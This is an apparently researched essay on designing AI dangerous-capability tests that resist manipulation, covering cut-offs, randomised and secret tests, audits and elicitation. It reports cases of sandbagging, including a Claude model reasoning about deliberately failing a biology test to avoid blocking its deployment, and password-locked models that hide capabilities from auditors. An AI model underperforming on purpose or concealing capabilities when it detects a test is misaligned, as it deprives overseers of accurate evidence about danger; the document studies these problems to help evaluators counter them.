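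The encouraging half of Proposition 3 doesn't apply to dangerous-capability tests. It assumes that more capable systems are better aligned, so the designer wants to trust them with more. In these tests, the danger comes largely from what users could do with the model, which by definition rises with true capability. A model that can design a pathogen is a greater risk if malicious users have access to it, even if it has no bad aims of its own. The closest case is therefore rising bias, where the test adds nothing.

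In some other ways, the designer is better off when a developer hides capability than when an AI does. An AI can fail on purpose just by choosing wrong answers, whereas a developer usually has to pay for training and may damage the model's useful abilities. The AI in the theory also knows its own type, while a developer may not know how much capability remains after training. However, the designer can physically prevent an AI from using a tool, but can often only punish a developer that breaks the conditions of a release.

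### The model as a second strategic player

A model might try to lower its score even if its developer never does. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 took a biology test after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, the model worked out the correct answers and planned to answer some questions wrong to stay under the 50% threshold. It then reconsidered, partly because it suspected that its ethics were being tested, and submitted the correct answers.

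Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, prove that sandbagging is the optimal behaviour for rational agents in a simple model of repeated tests. But an AI model can also underperform without any such reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to weeds that came to look like crops because farmers pulled up the ones that didn't. They also describe an experiment in which researchers removed digital organisms that replicated too fast during test periods. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in the tests and fast the rest of the time. Similarly, a developer that retrains every model that fails and keeps every model that passes could select for concealment without intending to.

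If the model itself is strategic, fines affect it only through what the developer does in response. An honest developer can have a dishonest model, so the designer can't treat a truthful statement by the developer as evidence that the score is right. The model also loses almost nothing by giving wrong answers, so the free-imitation proof applies better to the model than to the developer, as long as the model recognises the test and knows that a low score leads to release.

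The developer could help or hinder the evaluator. A company that wants to know what its model can do will help the evaluator, and it controls the training that could bring out a hidden capability. A company that mainly wants to pass has little reason to look for sandbagging that works in its favour. The designer could give developers more reason to find hidden capabilities by holding them responsible for any that are discovered later, whoever hid them.

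### What costs restore

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) shows how much a test can achieve when the cost of cheating may be too low to prevent it. In its main example, a manufacturer can install software that lowers a car's emissions during the test, and the regulator wants to approve only the cars that really meet the emissions standard. If cheating is free, the test reveals nothing, and the regulator must either approve all the cars or reject them all. If cheating is expensive enough, setting a stricter standard for the test lets the regulator approve all the cars that comply and no others.

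Between these extremes, the best test gives some applicants only a chance of approval. In the running example, no cut-off worked well when lowering the score cost $250,000 a point, since even a cut-off of 0 passed every model below 48. Suppose instead that the chance of passing falls evenly from 100% at a score of 0 to zero at 48, and stays at zero above that. A developer whose model is at 44 then has a one-in-12 chance of passing without any training, which is worth $1 million. Spending $11 million to reach a score of 0 and gain $12 million would also leave it with $1 million, so it has no reason to train.

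The developers of safe models face the same tie. The designer can break it by slightly lowering the chance of passing for scores between 0 and 40, so that these developers train down to 0 and pass. The dangerous models between 40 and 48, which would all pass under a cut-off of 0, now have at most a one-in-six chance of passing.

The best test changes gradually as cheating gets cheaper. In the following table, models are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the benefit or harm of releasing one is proportional to its distance from the danger line:

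| Cost per point | Chance for a safe model | Chance for a model at 44 | Chance for a model at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| $250,000 | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| $100,000 | 67% | 30% | 17% |
| $0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first three rows, safe models get these chances only after their developers train them down to the score the designer demands. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that the best test must work this way. In what they call productive falsification, the designer sets the standard too high and relies on deserving applicants to cheat to meet it. The safe developers' spending in the running example was therefore part of the best solution when the test can't detect cheating.

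A regulator would struggle to defend this kind of lottery, because it would have to release one in twelve of the models that openly scored 44 just to discourage their developers from hiding the capability. If the dangerous capability is helping to make a biological weapon, the regulator might prefer to fail every model.

Seeing how much cheating occurs helps the evaluator a great deal. Perez-Richet and Skreta study a model in which applicants are either good or bad and the decision-maker can observe the applicant's cheating strategy. The best test then gives the decision-maker at least half the value of perfect information, even when cheating requires no effort or money. This test has a range of borderline results that are just good enough for approval if nobody cheats. Any cheating mixes more bad applicants into these results, so the decision-maker starts to reject the weakest of them, and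 the applicant loses approvals. An AI developer would make its strategy observable by letting the evaluator inspect how it trained the model.

Testing for longer is not a simple solution. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) analyse a probation period during which a bad candidate can work at imitating a good one. They find that the need to deter imitation limits how intensively the employer can test at any moment.

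### Fewer possible imitations

The free-imitation proof assumes that a dangerous model can look exactly like a safe one. Real imitation may be less exact. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists several signs of sandbagging, such as correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, or uneven results on equally hard tasks. Dyer and colleagues construct a statistical test that uses sequences of scores to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence. But these methods work only against imperfect imitation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team hide capabilities and another look for them. Good imitation of a weaker model defeated the methods that relied on the model's outputs alone, but further training consistently brought out the full performance.

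Better elicitation reduces how much capability a model can hide. Suppose the evaluator can always bring the score to within 10 points of true capability. A model at the danger line of 40 can then score no lower than 30, so a cut-off just under 30 stops every dangerous model, even if the developer loses nothing by hiding capability. The designer no longer needs to know how much the developer values passing or how much it loses by hiding each point. If those losses also limit how much the developer hides, the margin only has to cover the smaller limit. In the running example, the developer would be willing to hide 12 points but can hide only 10, so a margin of 10 is enough.

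Bergemann and colleagues mention that elicitation could narrow the range of possible claims in this way. However, their proof that truthful rules are sufficient no longer applies, because a model at 60 can pass for one at 50, and a model at 50 can pass for one at 40, but a model at 60 can't pass for one at 40. The best rule may then reward hiding. For example, with a cut-off just under 30, a safe model at 35 fails if it shows its full ability and passes if it hides a little over 5 points.

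### Duties that don't depend on the score

If designers can't make low scores expensive or hard to produce, they can stop rewarding low scores. The common cap in Proposition 3 does this by giving the AI the same limit whatever it scores. The equivalent for developers would be to require the same security, monitoring and filters for every model in some broad class, which must be defined by something other than the test. California's SB 53 already uses revenue to decide which developers face penalties, although the safety frameworks it enforces may still depend on test results.

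When every developer has the same duties regardless of its score, nobody gains by scoring low, so developers have less reason to distort the results. The evaluator can then use the scores to decide which safeguards to develop next or what to warn other companies about.

The disadvantage of uniform duties is that developers of safe models bear them in full. If passing is worth $12 million because it spares the developer these duties, uniform duties cost $12 million per safe model. The cut-off of 28 stopped every dangerous model at an average cost of $1.8 million per safe model. Uniform duties are therefore a poor choice when lowering a score is expensive, but they may be the best choice when it costs almost nothing.

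The designer can reduce the burden by limiting each model to the capability it has shown. Bergemann and colleagues point out that such a limit takes nothing away from an honest AI, because it forbids only what the AI can't do anyway. For example, if a developer's model scores low on virology, the designer could require a filter that blocks advanced help with virus experiments. The filter removes little of value if the score is right, and it stops many users from reaching the capability if the developer or the model has hidden it. In practice, users of an honest model still lose a little, because real filters also block some harmless requests. Filters also offer no protection once someone has the weights.

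Permissions can also change after release. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends Bergemann and colleagues' framework to a continuing relationship, in which later permissions depend on earlier reports and on what monitoring reveals. Suppose passing is worth $1 million a month for a year, but monitoring exposes a hidden capability after three months and the developer then has to withdraw the model. A false low score is then worth only $3 million. If lowering the score costs $1 million a point, the margin shrinks from 12 points to 3 and the cut-off rises to 37, which means far fewer safe models need retraining.

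## Secret, random and renewed tests

The cut-off of 28 works because developers know it and can aim for it. If the designer kept the rule secret, developers would have to guess it, and a margin might seem unnecessary.

A designer could hide the cut-off, the questions or the kind of task. In OpenAI's virology test, the cut-off is 31%, there are 322 questions, and the task is about failed virus experiments. A developer that has never seen the questions can still train its model on similar ones if it knows the kind of task. A developer that writes the rule and runs the test itself, as the large companies mostly do, knows all three, so secrecy requires an outside evaluator.

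### Hiding the cut-off

Besides the risk of leaks, Hardt and colleagues cite transparency as a reason to publish the rule, since it is desirable and sometimes legally required. But they accept that in some cases only a secret rule may classify well.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that sets a threshold with gaming in mind but doesn't publish it. Applicants estimate the threshold from decisions about other people. The "price of opacity" is the bank's error rate with the threshold secret minus its error rate with the same threshold published. According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), the 2021 paper was the first to show that this price can be positive, in which case the bank would make fewer errors by publishing the threshold.

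Suppose the designer in the running example keeps the cut-off of 28 secret. If the developer of the safe model at 35 guesses that the cut-off is 31, it spends $4 million to bring the score down to 31, and the model fails. If the developer guesses 20, it gives up because reaching 20 would cost $15 million, and the model fails. The dangerous model at 45 fails whatever its developer guesses, because its score would have to fall by 17 points and its developer will pay for at most 12.

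In this example, secrecy only turns passes into fails, and Ghalme and colleagues prove that this holds throughout their model. Some of the new fails may correct mistakes. If passing were really worth $20 million, a public cut-off of 28 would let through dangerous models between 40 and 48, and secrecy would stop some of them. But if secrecy changes more than twice as many results as the public rule gets wrong, fewer than half of the changes can be corrections, so the secret rule makes more mistakes than the public one.

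In their simulation with artificial data, secrecy added about 50 percentage points to the error rate when applicants had seen only a few decisions, and about 30 points when they had seen a hundred. With 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper, it added about 9 points at first and still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. Applicants who knew few other borrowers did worst. A small AI company that has rarely dealt with the evaluator would be at a similar disadvantage.

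A designer who fears one dangerous release far more than many delayed safe ones might accept this trade-off. However, the protection works only if the secret cut-off already includes the margin. If the designer relied on secrecy and put the cut-off at 40, a leak would let through every model below 52. Developers can also find a secret cut-off by repeatedly training a failed model to score one point lower and resubmitting it, so the designer would have to limit resubmissions.

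Secrecy also makes it harder for the designer to learn from experience. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) analyse a designer who adjusts the rule as applicants arrive one by one. The applicants can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. After the designer corrects a bad rule, applicants keep responding to the old one for a while. If each rule in that average has 90% of the weight of the next, this lag can make the worst-case number of mistakes about ten times as large.

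A secret rule also makes scores harder to interpret. Under a public rule, a developer that can't afford to pass has no reason to train its model to change the score, so a failing score shows the model's true capability. Under a secret rule, a score of 35 could come from a safe model that nobody trained this way or from a dangerous one whose developer guessed the rule wrong. Shao and colleagues prove that this kind of confusion can multiply the number of mistakes. Their results concern the worst case for a designer who doesn't use randomness, when some rule would classify everyone correctly.

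### Publishing the odds

Randomness can discourage gaming without depending on a secret. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) let the designer publish a chance of acceptance for each possible score. In the running example, the chance could be 100% up to a score of 28 and then fall by one twelfth per point, reaching zero at 40. A point of training would then buy one twelfth of $12 million, which is the $1 million it costs, so no developer would gain by training:

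| True capability | Gain with a fixed cut-off of 28, after training costs | Chance of passing with published odds | Expected gain with published odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (safe) | $12 million | 100% | $12 million |
| 31 (safe) | $9 million | 75% | $9 million |
| 35 (safe) | $5 million | 42% | $5 million |
| 39 (safe) | $1 million | 8% | $1 million |
| 45 (dangerous) | $0 | 0% | $0 |

Developers do equally well on average under both rules. Braverman and Garg prove their main theorem with the same construction. They take any rule, work out each applicant's net benefit after subtracting what they would spend to meet it, and accept the applicant with that probability. Nobody then gains by changing their data, and the new rule is at least as good as the original by their measure, accuracy minus the amount that deserving applicants spend on gaming.

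The fixed cut-off is better for the public because it releases every safe model, while the lottery holds back 15% of them if they are spread evenly between 0 and 40. The theorem applies only if the designer gives wasted spending at least as much weight as accuracy. Perez-Richet and Skreta's designer cares only about the decisions, so that designer does better by making safe applicants falsify their results.

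Lotteries improve accuracy when the designer can't raise a fixed threshold high enough to deter gaming. In one of Braverman and Garg's examples, there are only two possible scores. The half of applicants who start with the higher score deserve acceptance, and the others can reach that score for half of what acceptance is worth. The designer can't require more than the higher score, so every fixed rule gets half of the decisions wrong. If the designer always accepts the higher score and accepts the lower one half of the time, nobody gains by raising their score and 75% of the decisions are right.

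The designer has to stick to the lottery, however. Since nobody trains, a designer who sees a score of 35 knows that the model is safe and is tempted to pass it whatever the draw. Braverman and Garg prove that any lottery more accurate than the best fixed rule creates this temptation. They suggest making the data noisier instead, since it may be easier for designers to commit to seeing less than to ignore what they have seen. A short test adds such noise. If a model can answer 40% of all possible questions, its score on a random 50 will be between about 33% and 47% two times in three. A fixed cut-off then works somewhat like a lottery, and the designer has no exact score to use instead.

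Resubmissions are a problem here too. In the earlier lottery for cases where lowering a score is easy, a dangerous model scoring 44 had a one-in-twelve chance of passing. If its developer could submit twelve slightly different versions and get a separate draw for each, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 65%. The designer should therefore use a single draw for all closely related versions.

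### Drawing the test at random

A designer can also publish several tests and pick one at random after the developer has submitted its model. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, prove that the best published lottery over rules is never worse than the best single rule. In one of their examples, undeserving applicants are in the middle of a scale, with deserving ones on both sides. Any single threshold accepts one side, and the undeserving applicants all move there, so 61% of the decisions are wrong. If a coin toss decides which side counts, the undeserving applicants have to guess which, and the error rate falls to 50%.

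They also compare the lottery with choosing one rule and hiding it. Hiding a rule can work better while applicants act alone, but that advantage disappears once they share a few observations. The lottery remains effective because even someone who has seen every past decision can't predict the next draw.

For capability tests, drawing one test at random instead of running them all could save the evaluator a lot of work. Suppose there are four tests for a dangerous capability, passing is worth $12 million to the developer, and narrow fitting costs $4 million per test. If the evaluator runs all four, fitting the model to them costs $16 million, which is more than passing is worth. If the evaluator draws one, spending $4 million to fit the model to any one test gives a one-in-four chance of passing, which is worth only $3 million. Neither approach would deter the developer if fitting cost $2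 million per test. One random test therefore deters narrow fitting exactly when all four would, and the saving matters if each test is a long trial with human participants. This result requires that a dangerous model fails all four tests without training and that fitting it to one doesn't help with the others. Concealment that covers all four at once would break the second condition.

### What an unannounced task rewards

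Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, ask how a designer can reward performance on tasks that the designer doesn't even know about. Their evaluator wants a model to do well on everything that matters to society, with each task weighted by its importance, but knows only some of the tasks. The game has three steps:

1. The evaluator publishes how it will choose tasks and compute the score.
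2. The developer chooses a model.
3. The evaluator makes any random draws and publishes the score.

If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, only those tasks affect the score, so the developer chooses the model that does best on them, even if another model would be much better at the rest. Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed set announced by an evaluator with incomplete knowledge, there are cases where society gets a worse model than it could have had.

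The alternative is to draw one task at random from those the evaluator knows and score the model on that task alone. The developer doesn't know which tasks the evaluator knows, so it maximizes average performance according to its own beliefs about what might come up. If those beliefs match what matters to society, the developer builds the best model for society. Otherwise, the loss is at most

4B·TV,

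where B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the developer's beliefs into society's weights. If two tasks matter equally and the developer expects them with chances of 60% and 40%, TV is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4B. This is a loose guarantee, because the loss can never exceed B. The bound is therefore informative only if TV is below a quarter.

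A score based on one task is very noisy. Drawing ten tasks cuts the variance to about a tenth, but it also reveals ten tasks in every round. From these, the developer gradually learns which tasks the evaluator favours and can specialize in them. Let |F| be the number of tasks that matter and m the number of observations the developer has made. If the developer knows all the tasks and starts with correct beliefs, the loss is at most

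4Bm/(m + |F|).

With 1,000 tasks and 10 revealed per round, the bound is about 0.36B after 10 rounds and 2B after 100. From the 34th round, it exceeds B and so guarantees nothing. If only one task were revealed per round, the bound would be about 0.36B after 100 rounds. A developer that runs a fixed test itself sees all the questions the first time.

The leak does harm because the evaluator's selection is biased. If the evaluator drew tasks in proportion to their importance, a developer that learned the proportions would have no reason to neglect anything. The evaluator therefore has to look for neglected kinds of task, for example in reports of failures after release, and shift the test towards them, because new questions of the same kind would leave the bias in place. If it replaces a tenth of its selection each round, older observations go out of date, and the developer never knows more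 than it could learn from about 100 current observations. By the same formula, the bound stays at about 0.36B.

Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. They estimated eight underlying skills from 48 AI systems' answers to 13,542 questions, and built a pool of 400 tasks from the results. The simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that required none of four hidden skills. The simulated developer had a fixed amount of capacity to divide among all eight skills.

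With a published test, the developer neglected the hidden skills. With a random task, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best result for society. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never changed its selection, and it grew faster if the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. If the evaluator corrected its selection, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating rarely, as many public benchmarks do. Frequent renewal may be hard, though. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to the paper.

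### When developers want low scores

In Truong and colleagues' analysis, developers want high scores, and when they don't know the tasks in advance, they can get them only by making a broadly capable model. By the same reasoning, developers who want low scores would lower performance on every task that might come up. But a model can score below its true capability and not above it, so low scores across all these tasks may mean that the developer has removed the capabilities or only concealed them.

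Suppose a capability covers 20 kinds of task. Narrow fitting costs $500,000 per kind, removing the whole capability costs $8 million, and concealing it costs $3 million. If the evaluator announces which three kinds it will test, the developer fits the model to those for $1.5 million. If the evaluator could test any of the 20, fitting the model to all of them would cost $10 million. Removal would be cheaper, but concealment would be cheaper still, so the developer would conceal the capability. It would remove the capability only if concealment cost more than $8 million.

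Truong and colleagues' evaluator cares about average performance, but a model that is dangerous on only one of the 20 kinds of task can still be unsafe to release. Testing one kind at random would then find the danger 5% of the time, and testing ten would find it half the time. It therefore seems better to test every known kind with secret questions, and to add some unannounced kinds, than to test only one kind drawn at random.

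Secret questions also do little against concealment if the model can tell that it is being tested. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the hiding team trained models to underperform under certain conditions, and a password restored the capability. A model trained this way could fail new questions as reliably as old ones. In Kovařík and colleagues' game, an evaluator tests one copy of an AI and then deploys another. If the test is well designed, neither copy can tell which situation it is in, so a model that holds back during the test must also hold back when customers use it. Holding back would be expensive for the developer if customers pay for the skill being tested, such as finding flaws in software, but would cost little if only attackers want that skill. In that case, a determined attacker might still bring out the hidden skill.

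### Whether cleverer questions help

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) shows the limits of preventing cheating in fairness audits through careful choice of a limited number of questions. The auditor tries to measure how much more often a system accepts people from one group than from another. The company that runs the system answers the auditor's questions and may then switch to another model, as long as the new one gives the same answers to those questions.

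The gap between the groups can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the uncertainty before the audit is 2. If the company's type of model can fit any set of answers, the company could still accept everyone the auditor didn't ask about in one group and reject everyone the auditor didn't ask about in the other, or do the reverse. The uncertainty after the audit is therefore 2 minus the sum of the shares of the two groups that the auditor asked about. Asking about 10% of each group leaves an uncertainty of 1.8, and reducing it to 0.1 would require asking about 95% of each group. Only the number of people asked about in each group matters, so no method of choosing them beats random sampling.

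Simpler models leave less room to manipulate an audit. In experiments with three data sets and audits of 10% of the data, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues found that linear models were hard to manipulate on the two larger sets. The most flexible models, which were decision trees, left auditors with nearly the maximum uncertainty on two of the three sets. The experiments didn't include language models, but these are far more flexible than those decision trees.

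The same argument applies to a capability score. If an evaluator asks 10% of the relevant questions and the model gets them all wrong, its score on the whole set could still be anywhere from 0% to 90%. But this range matters only if the developer can change the model after seeing the questions. If the developer has to freeze the model's weights first, 100 randomly drawn questions will usually give its score to within about 10 percentage points. The evaluator then needs a way to check that the developer releases the same weights. Even so, random sampling measures only the score. It won't reveal a capability that the model conceals, because the model will get the unasked questions wrong too.

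### Hiding which answers count

Companies can also respond to an audit by correcting only what the auditor looks at. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, run the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up, which made the problem look smaller than it was. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, use this case to motivate an audit in which the company can't see which answers the auditor reads.

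A company may be able to pass an ordinary fairness audit by changing very few answers. If the auditor asks about 400 people, half from each group, a company whose gap is one percentage point above what the auditor tolerates can pass by changing two answers. In the new audit, the company and the auditor agree on a much longer list, and the company answers all of it and commits to the answers. The auditor then reads a random sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up entries without revealing which ones. In the paper's timings, a lookup took less than four seconds even in an eight-gigabyte database.

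Suppose the list has 2,000 people, again half from each group, and the auditor reads 400 answers. The company now has to reduce the gap across the whole list, and by more than one point, because the sample might show a larger gap than the list. To have a 95% chance of passing, their formula gives

(0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000,

or about 220 changed answers, where 0.209 is the allowance for sampling error. They treat this as the minimum, but the proof shows only that it is enough. A company that would settle for about an even chance could change 10 answers. The allowance can also be larger than the gap that the auditor tolerates, in which case the company can do no more than remove its own gap entirely.

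This happened in all seven experiments, where the company tried to hide half of its gap. The company had to change about four times as many answers as in an ordinary audit. Half of this increase came from the list being twice as long as the sample, and the other half from closing the whole gap.

The more answers the company changes, the easier it is to catch. The auditor includes some questions whose honest answers it already knows, for example from the company's public service, and checks whether the company's answers match. With 50 such questions, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90% for racial gaps in a data set on reoffending. In a data set on hate speech, where the gap was tiny and one group was small, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

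Check questions could work much better on capability tests. To lower its score from 45 to 28, a model must get wrong 17 of every 45 questions it could answer correctly, or about 38%. If the evaluator includes five questions it knows the model can answer, and the developer can't recognise them, the model has about a 91% chance of getting at least one wrong. Such questions are hard to find because an unreleased model has no public version whose answers the evaluator could compare. The evaluator might instead repeat a question within what looks like ordinary work. This would expose a model that underperforms only on tests, but not one that gives the same wrong answers everywhere.

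Hiding which questions will be scored adds less protection against a developer that trains a model to fail at virology, because the same training run spoils 50 answers or 5,000. It is a greater obstacle to a company that has to edit hundreds of answers one by one. The long list also shows the developer every question that might count, which makes it easier to fit the model narrowly to those questions. Answering thousands of items in advance is feasible for multiple-choice questions but expensive for agent tasks that each run for hours.

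Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues mention a stronger version in which the company's model processes encrypted questions, so the company never sees them. They consider it too slow and restrictive for now. An evaluator that can run the weights on its own computers could keep its questions secret without encryption.

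## Testing what the model can be made to do

Secret questions don't reveal a concealed capability, but an evaluator with more access to the model can try to bring it out by writing better prompts, giving the model tools or training it further. With this kind of elicitation, the score measures the best performance the evaluator can get rather than what the model does when simply asked.

### What the developer still gains

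Suppose a model in the running example has a true capability of 45, and its developer trains it until it scores 34. The evaluator then tries to raise the score, and is exactly as good at this as the most capable person likely to misuse the model. With a cut-off at the danger line of 40, the result depends on what the training did:

| How the score fell to 34 | Score after elicitation | What a misuser could get | Result |
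|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | 45 | 45 | Fails |
| Narrow fitting | 45 | 45 | Fails |
| Removal | 34 | 34 | Passes |
| Half removal, half concealment | 39.5 | 39.5 | Passes |

Concealing a capability costs the developer money and gains it nothing, so the developer has no reason to try, and the designer doesn't need to add a margin to the cut-off for gaming. Removing the capability still lowers the score, because the evaluator can't bring out a capability the model no longer has.

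Real evaluators will recover only part of what a developer hides. If they recover three quarters, a developer willing to spend $12 million can hide 12 points, but the evaluators recover 9, so a margin of 3 points is enough. Elicitation therefore raises the developer's cost per point that stays hidden from $1 million to $4 million.

If concealment is free, a model at the danger line can hide all 40 points. The evaluator brings back 30 of them, so the cut-off should be just under 30. The same calculations for other shares give these cut-offs:

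| Share of hidden capability recovered | Cut-off if hiding a point costs $1 million | Cut-off if hiding is free |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | None works |
| Half | 34 | Just under 20 |
| Three quarters | 37 | Just under 30 |
| All | 40 | Just under 40 |

### How hard the evaluator should try

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when a test of this kind can give an upper limit on danger. The evaluator substitutes a red team at least as capable as the people it is worried about. This seems achievable for lone terrorists, because a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers them and each contractor is probably more skilled. The limit holds only while the model and the conditions of its use stay the same, and the evaluator has to argue that results on a stand-in task carry over to the real one.

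Barnett and Thiergart (2024) are less optimistic in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They accept that evaluators can probably do better than amateurs, but doubt that they can match a state, whose abilities are mostly secret. They also argue that no evaluation can establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, because nobody can tell whether they have found the best way to elicit them. For misuse, though, the designer only needs a limit on what people could get from the model. A limit on everything the model can do matters if it might act on its own and use abilities that no human managed to elicit.

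The choice of testers affects the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model, describes tests in which chemists with more expertise got more from the model. In another exercise, six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using language models, worked on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist did better than all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. A red team made up only of virologists might therefore miss what a skilled user of language models could get from the model.

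An evaluator can also train a model too much. With enough text and computation, it could teach a model biology that the developer had removed. If no likely misuser could do the same, the higher score would overstate the danger, and developers would have less reason to remove capabilities. In a simpler example from Redwood Research, even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to behave differently whenever the year 2024 appears in its prompt, so training a model to do this reveals little about what it could do before. The evaluator can make the training tasks less similar to the test, but it might then miss a model that holds back only on the test tasks.

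METR published guidelines in 2024 that help with this choice by sorting a model's failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures, such as refusals or broken tools, have an easy fix that works on nearly every task. The evaluator fixes them or counts the attempt as a success, as OpenAI did when it counted Astra's refusals as correct answers.
- Real failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to correct them on practice tasks, but lets any that remain on the final test stand.
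- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on one task and may hurt on another. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of time. The evaluator can treat these as spurious or work on them in practice first.

The categories limit how much an evaluator can lower a score by giving up early. METR added that excluding or repeating attempts should not lower the total, and that ideally a second team should try to beat the first team's result. It called its recommendations informed guesses and had not tested whether failures fall into these categories.

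### How long the result lasts

Barnett and Thiergart describe how quickly such a result can go out of date. In one test of hacking ability, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better way to work through the problem, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. If the danger line had been at 40%, the model would have passed the first test easily, and no margin below that line could have covered the 66-point rise.

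The designer can repeat the test on a hosted model as methods for eliciting its capabilities improve. The red team can read about new methods just as misusers can, and the developer can add safeguards if the new score is too high. Redwood Research notes that this works only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers.

A developer can't take back weights once it has published them, and no red team can match what everyone else will do with the model in the following years. The designer therefore has to forecast how much elicitation will improve and lower the cut-off accordingly. Barnett and Thiergart point out that publication or theft also removes evaluators' usual advantages over attackers, such as being able to fine-tune the model.

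The developer can at least try the obvious kinds of retraining before publishing the weights. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to perform as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks, and concluded that the retrained model still fell short of the High level. This was a much better basis for deciding whether to publish the weights than a test of the unmodified model, but it covered only the methods OpenAI had at the time.

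### What auditors found and missed

Taylor and colleagues also used their game to measure how well auditors can identify models that have been made to underperform. The hiding team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless but could behave oddly. An auditing team of three or four people had to identify the two underperforming models. In the final round, it had 160 person-hours in which it could not train the models, then another 80 in which it could. An earlier practice round used five easier models.

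| Stage | Underperforming models caught | Harmless models wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| Practice round | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final round, without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final round, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The auditors classified one of the five final models correctly without training and two with it. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. In the first stage, they wrote that they would be confident in releasing only one of the models, and that model turned out to be deliberately underperforming.

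The auditors had relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. They found harmless habits suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. One model they accused was a copy of their trusted comparison model, with added layers that did nothing. Prompts raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of the underperforming ones. Simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity did point to the right model, but double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

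Training worked much better. The auditors trained a model on one correct solution to a task and then measured its performance on similar tasks. This exposed the model that underperformed on many subjects, and its performance rose above the level it reached when given the password that switched this behavior off. The other model underperformed only on hacking tasks, and the auditors ran out of time before they could train it on one. When the researchers did so afterwards, its score rose by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13.

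Some harmless models also improved. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which is partly why the auditors kept accusing it. In noughts and crosses, most models reached almost 100% after seeing one game, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

These false alarms matter less for a cut-off, which only requires the score after elicitation, than for an accusation of sandbagging, where the auditor has to know why the score rose. If a misuser could also show the model one correct solution, the harmless model's extra 10 points are part of its true capability. The improvement in noughts and crosses isn't, because the model could only repeat one game. An evaluator can tell the two kinds of improvement apart by testing the trained model on tasks whose answers aren't in the example.

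Capabilities that the evaluator doesn't think to train for are a bigger problem. Training on a single science question raised the hacking score of the model that underperformed broadly by 17 points. For the model that held back only on hacking, training on other subjects recovered none of its hacking ability. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't help with either. In terms of the earlier table, the auditors' training recovered everything on the tasks it covered but sometimes nothing on other tasks.

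Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training now to remove possible sandbagging, and treat detection as a longer-term problem. They warn that it may be harder to bring out the full abilities of models that reason about when to underperform than those of the models in the game. Both underperforming models in the final round also came from the same original model. The false-alarm rates are rough because the two rounds included only ten models.

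### When training doesn't bring a capability out

Redwood Research breaks the case for training into conditions that the evaluator can check. The first is that if a model holds back on the test, it also holds back on the training tasks. This can fail by chance when there are few tasks. Suppose an evaluator randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back on only one task, that task has a 50% chance of ending up in the test, where training may not affect the model's performance on it.

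The second condition is that the training rewards a better performance than the model has been giving. Training on human examples may not do this if the model is better than the humans or works best in a different way. Redwood Research mentions AI agents that checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts on the same research tasks. Training them to copy the experts could make them worse. Barnett and Thiergart raise the related problem that nobody can write examples of kinds of security flaw that humans haven't discovered.

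In hacking tests, a program can often check whether an attack worked, so the evaluator can let the model try many approaches and reward the ones that succeed, without knowing the solution in advance. This is harder in biology, where checking an answer may require weeks in a laboratory or an experiment that nobody should run. Elicitation may therefore give a tighter upper limit on a model's hacking ability than on its ability to help with biological weapons.

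The third condition is that the training removes the underperformance. A model could avoid trying its best strategies, so that the training never rewards them. Redwood Research suggests that people could tell the model which strategy to try and check that it does.

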